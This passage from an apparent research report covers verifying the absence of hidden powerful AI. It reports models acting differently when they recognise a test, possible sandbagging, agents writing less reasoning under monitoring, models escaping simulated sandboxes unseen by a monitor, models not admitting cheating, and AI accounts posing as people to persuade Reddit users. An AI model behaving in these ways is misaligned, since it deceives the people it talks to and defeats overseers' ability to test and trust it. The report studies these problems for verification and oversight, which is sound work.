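It is harder to say how much this changes the results. cheema complains that Anthropic's card gives almost no estimate of how far the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. In an informal experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) found a large effect in its sister model, Fable 5.2. In a situation that tempted it to cheat, the model took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

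This was a couple of days' work on a single test environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. It also appears to conflict with a study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). They found that when models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. But that study came out before Fable 5.2, and the result for Fable 5.1 agrees with it, so the newest models may be different.

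peralice measured how honestly a model behaves, not how much it can do. A model that cheats less when it thinks somebody is watching has not hidden an ability. Still, the experiment suggests that at least one leading model acts differently when it knows about a test, and a verifier who used to assume that no model would do so has to put a higher figure on the chance of sandbagging. In the earlier example, going from no chance to 30 per cent more than tripled the doubt that remained after a failed test. One outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment, meaning whether its goals are acceptable, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

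Access to the model's internals may help here too. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. This behaviour was also planted, so the researchers knew what they were trying to undo.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Most leading models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers who read it would easily catch a model that wrote that it was going to fail on purpose. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper that Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, called this method promising but imperfect and warned that it might not last. In December 2025, OpenAI found that monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

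The method depends on models needing to write down their reasoning, and this need is decreasing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report for AISI, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

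Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors had found steadier growth in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Across more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, the length of task that models can do without visible reasoning doubled roughly once a year. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take almost three years. Astra therefore looks like a jump ahead of the trend, although the two studies used different questions.

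The main cause may be better pretraining. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss, reason better without visible steps. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation. If this link holds, the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining is also making its models' reasoning harder to read, and a developer couldn't easily avoid this without giving up some of the progress.

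Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI found that they struggled to do this. By December, AISI found that recent models could more often leave out particular content when told to, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. AISI tested models only when they were explicitly instructed to do this, and has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. But according to 凤凰网, OpenAI has noticed that its agents write much less of their reasoning when they know they are being monitored.

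A monitor that cannot see a model's reasoning can judge only its actions. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

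In May 2026, AISI warned in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on interviews with 25 experts, that oversight could get worse. Its lead author, Jordan Taylor, was personally more optimistic, saying that people could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things, for example by reading their reasoning or because the AIs admitted it. Both examples look weaker now, because in July most of the models that AISI caught cheating would not admit it, and by December reading their reasoning had become less reliable.

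AISI still considers monitoring useful where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Sandbagging may not take much reasoning, since a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down can presumably also get it wrong on purpose.

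## Observing the world's AI chips and data centres

Verifiers have to find the computers before they can test the models on them or measure the power they use. Nobody holds a full inventory of the world's AI chips, but researchers, reporters and investigators have spent several years looking for them, mostly without the owners' help. Their findings bear directly on the first of the five claims, that no significant amount of compute exists without the verifier's knowledge.

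### Reading a building from above

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes how staff get their leads from news stories, company announcements and sometimes luck. For example, while looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When they read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

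From above, an AI data centre resembles a warehouse with three additions: an electrical substation, a row of backup generators, and a great deal of cooling equipment. The cooling is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told the reporter of 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often has little other information about a site's power. The staff count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate how much heat equipment of that type and size can remove. Then

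IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server around it, gives the number of chips.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In practice, where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it, although the staff had adjusted the method using some of the same data. Misidentifying the type of cooling causes larger errors. The staff first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

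Air-quality permits provide a separate check. American data centres normally need one because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists how many generators a site has and how powerful each one is. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, though less reliably at the largest new sites.

Outside observers can find a data centre and estimate its size, but they cannot account for every chip inside. At Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI and Oracle are building a complex called Stargate, Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building. Some reported the power directly, and for others it had to be inferred from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Dividing by 1.4, its default allowance for cooling and other losses, leaves about 105 megawatts for the computers. If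 each chip draws 1,200 watts, or about 2,090 with its share of the server and network, one building holds about 50,000 chips. The lowest and highest estimates would give about 48,000 and 65,000. The difference of roughly 17,000 chips is more than three times the 5,000 older H100s that could cross the EU's training threshold in two months.

The method also works in a country that publishes less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Colour smears in the satellite images showed that the cooling fans were spinning, and cars outside one building suggested that people had started work there. By August 2026, the site was estimated to have 170 megawatts of IT power and as much computing speed as 81,000 H100 chips. But part of the calculation relies on a published report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were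 occupied, because satellite images cannot show whether racks are empty.

### The half that is missing

Epoch AI's data centre database covered 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15 per cent of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and 44 per cent of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The figure for 3 December 2026 is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

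Much of the rest may be missing because Epoch AI hasn't looked for it yet, rather than because owners are hiding it. The organisation puts the largest sites first, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and started with the United States. Its coverage has tripled in a year. A verifier still can't treat 46 per cent as the chance of finding a secret data centre, because the companies in the database filed permits and often publicised their plans, which a violator would not do.

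Epoch AI expects to miss obscure sites that no news story or database mentions, and warns that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. At the earlier figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, a site just under 100 megawatts could hold almost 100,000 of them. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from the outside. Amazon's standard design, for example, can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious external fans.

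Even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it. AI companies rent computing from other firms under contracts that are often secret, and one data centre can have several tenants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI explains its energy calculations but not how to analyse the images, so a verifier could not repeat all of the work from the published method.

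### Chips that went missing

A verifier could follow the chips instead, since only a few companies make the best ones. The United States has tried to do this since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Carlo Caro's commentary *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts the two statements and argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to know where its chips ended up.

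Most estimates put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in the hundreds of thousands. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a figure of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar central estimate of 466,000, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of these chips were newer and faster than the H100, so they amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

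Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. Its staff first added up the chips that prosecutors and reporters say left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. Their second estimate was based on the number of vendors inside China and how many chips each one sells. For 2024, they assumed that there were between 38 and 150 vendors, that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that roughly four fifths of smuggled chips passed through such vendors.

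| Method | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

*Epoch AI's estimates of compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.*

Two cases make up most of the first count. In one, US prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 80,000 chips, to a company that sent servers on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch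 AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected, which is also the probability a verifier most needs to know. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a plausible range from 10 to 80 per cent, partly because investigators detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. The count of sellers gives the estimate some support that doesn't depend on this assumption.

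Other researchers have published similar numbers, but they used some of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, and estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its estimate on CNAS's, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for counting sellers.

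Investigators keep finding new routes for diverting AI chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. Authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters.

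The scale of the leak is discouraging for a verifier trying to prove absence. Even if investigators had recovered 99 per cent of the smuggled compute, the remaining 6,600 H100-equivalents would be enough to cross the EU's threshold in two months. But a government checking its own territory ought to do better than the United States, which is trying to follow chips through many countries and into one where selling them is legal. Such a government could require owners to register their chips and could search their premises. Nobody has measured how much better it would do.

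### Timing a reply

Chips could also help to show where they are. In the most popular scheme, a trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The signature shows which chip answered, and the server measures how long the reply took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

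maximum distance = 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds) / 2.

Suppose a chip that is meant to be in Malaysia answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds. The chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server, which rules out every part of China. A very cautious verifier would assume the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Allowing for the round trip, this raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes China.

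Networks add delays, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because it may just have a poor connection. The method therefore needs servers near the main data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have already demonstrated the technique on H100s using ordinary rented servers. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended timing signals over satellite positioning, which is much more precise but easier to fake.

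In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the most thorough comparison so far. They judged five kinds of check by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by post and inventory software fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

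The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. In every scenario, signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up an alarm, and says signal timing has serious limitations. The team expects signal timing to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter. Feldgoise thinks that preventing all smuggling is impossible and that enforcement should aim to break up large rings. Breaking up large rings may be enough to slow a rival state, but a society that wants to show it has no powerful AI also has to worry about small rings.

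Like other signed statements from chips, the reply cannot be trusted if somebody has extracted the secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests.

A more ordinary problem is that some chips will not respond. A smuggled chip may not, but neither will a legitimate chip that has broken down or that its owner has switched off. If 1 per cent of a million legitimate chips are out of action on a given day, inspectors have 10,000 missing responses to explain. The scheme also covers only chips that somebody has enrolled in it, so it would not have found Huawei's own chips at Horinger.

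### The Chip Security Act

American legislators have been trying to make location checks compulsory since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the department would choose between on-site inspections and signal timing under that version. The Act then entered negotiations over the annual US defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026, and Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it includes the Act. Both houses of Congress still had to vote on the bill.

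The chip industry has opposed the bill for most of that time. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, remembers Nvidia's technical staff telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

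In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. The tool makes it hard to fully accept the claim that tracking chips is infeasible. However, verification requires catching owners who try to deceive the tracker, which is much harder than helping willing customers keep track of their chips.

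Nvidia also worries about trust, since foreign customers who suspect American surveillance might turn to Huawei. After the Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, the company insisted that the chips contained no kill switches or back doors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that signal timing would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the models or data on it, and that chip companies already collect more intrusive information about their customers. This answers the technical complaint but may not persuade a foreign government that distrusts the United States for other reasons.

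The most important objection to using chip tracking to find hidden AI is that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or helping an intermediary with ties to China train a model. Some advocates of tracking accept this distinction. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its work as separate things to verify. The Act deals mainly with location.

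Rehman, who has no legal training, has found a more practical flaw. The March version mentions "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or unannounced. The theory of inspection games supports this complaint. Foster intends to go further by proposing that advanced chips should need a licence before they can connect and operate. An unlicensed chip would be useless as well as suspicious, unless its owner could disable the check.

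### Hardware traces in finished models

In November 2026, Will DePue published a different kind of evidence, drawn from the models themselves. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined weights that Chinese companies had put online. Six models released since April 2026, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, contained traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Exporting these chips to China requires an American licence, and nobody has reported one.

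The inference relies on the random numbers that a developer assigns to a model's weights before training. A computer generates them from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed and procedure always produce the same sequence. An AI chip splits this work among its processor cores, and the number of cores affects which random number goes to which weight. Among Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint imprint of their starting values. DePue's team searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced the imprint.

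With so many combinations, some will match by accident. The team expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so coincidence is not a serious explanation. The team also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it agreed with the disclosure every time. Even 24 correct results out of 24 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 per cent, but for two of the six Chinese models the team also reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips. Specially configured AMD chips, which are also restricted, could leave the same trace, but the team ruled them out for one model and thought them very unlikely for the other five.

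The older models from these companies match Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H100. The newest models that the team could read from Alibaba, Tencent and several others also match Hopper, which suggests that the method does not match models to Blackwell indiscriminately.

The trace identifies the type of chip that produced the starting values. Training takes months and could in principle have happened on other hardware, though a developer would have little reason to switch. The trace doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them, so smuggled chips in China would leave the same trace as rented chips in Malaysia. Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips in other countries legally, unless sanctions or limits on the use of the chips apply. DePue's team does not claim to know where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke the law.

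The method could still be useful in an agreement that gives inspectors access to weights. If an operator declares that it trained a model on Hopper chips but the weights match Blackwell, the inspectors can ask about the discrepancy, even if the chips are gone. The method can't help with a model the inspectors have never seen. Developers also now know about it, and one with something to hide would take precautions, so the absence of a trace will be weaker evidence in future than it was for these models.

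### How small a site can be

DePue's team also estimated how many chips each model needed, assuming that it used the same chips throughout training. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the estimate is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. For MiniMax-M3, it is only 500 to 600. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the older DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek has disclosed that it used 2,048.

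At the power per chip assumed for Abilene, 3,000 Blackwell chips need less than 9 megawatts, including cooling. That is about a seventeenth of what one Abilene building needs, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites under 100 megawatts. The estimate covers only the final training run, and earlier experiments would need more chips or more time. Even so, satellites and permits can give a verifier good evidence that nobody has secretly built another data centre on the scale of Abilene, but much weaker evidence that nobody has trained another model like Kimi K3.

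Spreading the chips over many small sites would make them harder to see, but would reduce efficiency by the amount Rahman calculated. A violator might not need a secret building, because three thousand chips would take up about 6 per cent of one Abilene building, which looks the same from above whoever rents the chips.

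## Field studies of AI systems passing as people

The model behind a forum account or a remote contractor may run abroad, so evidence that no AI is using a human identity has to come from what members write or what they can prove about themselves.

### Thirty-four accounts on Reddit

The best-known field test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where almost 4 million users post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without the community's knowledge. The team created 34 accounts, according to Administrata, and the technology news site The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas.

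*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the team's method. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account published the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment first to check that it was harmless. The most successful version also used a model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. It earned deltas for 18 per cent of its comments, compared with 17 per cent for a version without personal details, 9 per cent for a model trained on past winning comments, and 3 per cent for human users.

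The comparison with humans is rougher than these figures suggest. The team answered 1,061 posts but discarded more than half of them because they were later deleted, and it had avoided posts that required recent knowledge. Across all 1,783 comments, the success rate was 7.7 per cent, still well above the human figure.

The team reports that no user said they suspected an AI had written the comments, but some may have kept quiet because a forum rule restricts accusations against other users. When the moderators later told the community about the experiment, they had to explain that the rule did not apply to that discussion. Reddit's automated spam filters did better than the users, hiding 21 of the 34 accounts according to Administrata, which fits the moderators' list of 13 accounts still active. But Reddit's chief lawyer said the company hadn't known about the experiment, so the filters had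 apparently hidden most of the accounts without anyone realising what they were.

The experiment became known only because the researchers told the moderators about it afterwards, as their ethics approval required. The moderators objected in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that users had not agreed to take part and that the accounts had used invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without asking the ethics commission again. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the instructions for the profiling model included the false claim that users had given informed consent.

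The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit threatened legal action. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the team apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

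Some tests of this kind could avoid the moderators' objections. Planting known violators, the precaution suggested earlier for other checks, would also work here if the community agreed to it in advance without being told which accounts were AIs. This would measure the probability of detection, which the Zurich experiment could not do because nobody in the forum was looking for AIs.

### Judges who know that one partner is a machine

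In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, knowing that one of them is a machine, and has to say which is the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran more than 1,000 such games, each lasting up to five minutes, with students and paid online participants. When the models were instructed to play a shy young person who used slang, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games and Llama 3.1-405B in 56 per cent. When the models had only a brief instruction to seem human, judges chose them in 36 and 38 per cent of games, respectively.

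The published version, Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, adds a test with 15-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games (89 of 150) and Llama in 56 per cent. They recognised ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 83 per cent of the time, so they were not guessing throughout. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made judges more accurate. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, but few judges did either.

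A score of 73 per cent also means that judges could have distinguished GPT-4.5 from people, since a judge who always picked the less convincing partner as the human would have been right 73 per cent of the time. This method requires a human for comparison, and it would stop working as soon as the machine's operator made it seem less human.

Other tests in 2026 gave mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested the expectation that the Finnish language and culture would trip up a model, but judges were right in only 17 of 36 games. With so few games, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 30 to 65 per cent. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), people joined three-minute group chats with small open-weight models and identified who was who with 72 per cent accuracy. The machines' messages were more than three times as long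 as the people's and had about half as many spelling mistakes. Speech seems to be harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues with 73 per cent accuracy.

A community usually has longer than 15 minutes to get to know its members. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 volunteers spent a week texting two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The volunteers trusted it more than the human partner, and 46 per cent installed a harmless app when it asked them to, compared with 18 per cent when the human did. A few briefly suspected it, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

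When the researchers then revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked it, where guessing would have produced about 11 right answers. The study attributes this to hindsight bias, which may explain why the signs seemed obvious afterwards but not why the volunteers chose correctly. A week of messages evidently contained enough information to identify the AI, but the volunteers had not used it because they had no reason to compare their partners. A real community never gets such a precise hint and knows at best that some of its members might be AIs.

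An AI could also replace a person whom the community already knows. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it imitate him to friends and colleagues. The friends and colleagues picked the real man in 13 of 20 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the rules kept players to a set topic and forbade the obvious check of asking about something only the real man would know.

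### Passing does not take a powerful AI

ELIZA, which follows a short list of written rules, won 23 per cent of its five-minute games, slightly more than GPT-4o did with only brief instructions. The Zurich accounts ran on ordinary commercial and open-weight models from 2024. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do so. A verifier who exposes a fake person therefore learns little about whether the system behind it meets the threshold for a powerful AI. The verifier would still have to identify the model, a problem that also arises when investigators try to trace a cyberattack to an AI. Conversely, a powerful AI doing research may never need to talk to anyone.

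None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. They also did not test whether an AI could hold a job for a year, run a registered company, or deceive colleagues who had money at stake and could demand a meeting. The Zurich accounts came closest to taking part in a community as ordinary members, but a researcher approved everything they posted.

### Reading the text by machine

Software can find patterns that human readers miss. The simplest detectors, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains, use a language model to calculate how predictable a text is:

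score = average of log p(each word, given the words before it).

A high score suggests an AI author, because language models tend to choose likely words. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are instead neural networks trained on many examples of human and AI writing. Pangram's developers pair human texts with very similar AI texts, so that the network learns from the remaining differences.

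The best detectors make very few mistakes on ordinary AI text. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that Pangram's error rates on medium and long texts were close to zero. Some free tools flagged up to 78 per cent of human writing, according to BFI's 2025 summary of the study, which has the same title. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7 per cent of fully AI-written documents with a false-alarm rate of essentially zero. General-purpose models have also become good detectors, with Claude Opus 5.5 catching about 93 per cent.

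An AI posing as a particular person will try to write like that person. Epoch AI tested three detectors on human writing, on AI text from a basic prompt, and on AI text that imitated a specific author. The detectors missed at most 0.7 per cent of the basic AI text but far more of the imitations, The Decoder reported. The commercial tools also lose accuracy below 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, and many forum comments are shorter than that.

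Detectors also disagree more on real documents than these tests suggest. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified 108 of 500 articles as human-written after Pangram had labelled all 500 as AI-written. Nobody knows which tool was right, because real articles, unlike those in test sets, come with no reliable record of whether a person or an AI wrote them. Many may also mix human and AI writing.

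### Watermarks

A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", with a new division for each word. The model slightly favours green words. Anyone with the key can then count them. In a text of 200 words, an unmarked author would use about 100 green words. If the text has 140, the excess is

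(140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7 standard deviations,

which would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts. Google has used a related scheme, SynthID, in its Gemini models since 2024.

A watermark is strong evidence that an AI wrote a text, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that a human did. The developer has to add the watermark, so someone hiding an AI would choose a model without one. People who run open-weight models can also leave it out, and thorough rewording weakens it.

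### As machine text approaches human text

There is a mathematical limit on what any detector can do with a single text. Let δ measure how far the range of texts an AI writes differs from the range that humans write, from 0 if the two are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. Then, for every possible detector,

detection probability ≤ false-alarm rate + δ.

If δ is 0.9, a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can catch at most 91 per cent of AI texts. That limit falls to 11 per cent if δ is 0.1, and if δ is zero the detector is no better than guessing. Better models can imitate people more closely, so some researchers conclude that detection will eventually fail.

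The usual reply is that a verifier can check many comments from the same account. Suppose a detector flags 11 per cent of an AI's comments and 1 per cent of a human's, and the verifier has 300 comments from each account. An AI would have about 33 flagged comments and a human about 3. If the verifier accused every account with 15 or more, it would miss fewer than one AI in a thousand and accuse fewer than one human in a million. With enough comments, it could detect any AI that didn't imitate humans perfectly.

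This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but the detector will repeatedly flag a person whose natural style resembles an AI's. The calculation also requires plenty of text, and the Zurich accounts averaged only about 52 comments each.

### Five hundred people under suspicion

Because of the base-rate problem, even the best detectors could accuse many more humans than AIs in a large community. GPTZero and Pangram raised no false alarms on the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. Suppose the rate is 0.5 per cent, and the verifier checks one long text from each of 100,000 members, 34 of whom are AIs. At Pangram's detection rate of 96.7 per cent, the verifier would find about 33 of the AIs and falsely accuse about 500 people, or 15 for every AI found.

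Checking more texts makes this worse if a single flag is enough for an accusation. With ten texts per member, about 4,900 people would be accused. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false alarms in real applications were more common per applicant than per essay. The per-essay rate also rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts and low-confidence results from GPTZero counted as flags.

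If the true false-alarm rate were 1 in 10,000, the verifier would accuse only ten people along with the 33 AIs. But to establish a rate that low, someone would have to test about 30,000 human texts without a single false alarm, and the texts would have to come from people and conversations like those in that community.

### Proving that a member is human

A society could instead ask its members to prove that they are people. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" that would do this without revealing who the person is. They would work roughly as follows:

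1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential from that issuer.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret key, and the issuer signs a credential tied to it.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one.
4. The phone also gives the website a pseudonym. It is always the same on that site, so one person cannot open a thousand accounts, but different on every other site, so the sites cannot compare records.

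The first step proves that a human once appeared before the issuer, but the later steps prove only that whoever is using the account has access to that person's key.

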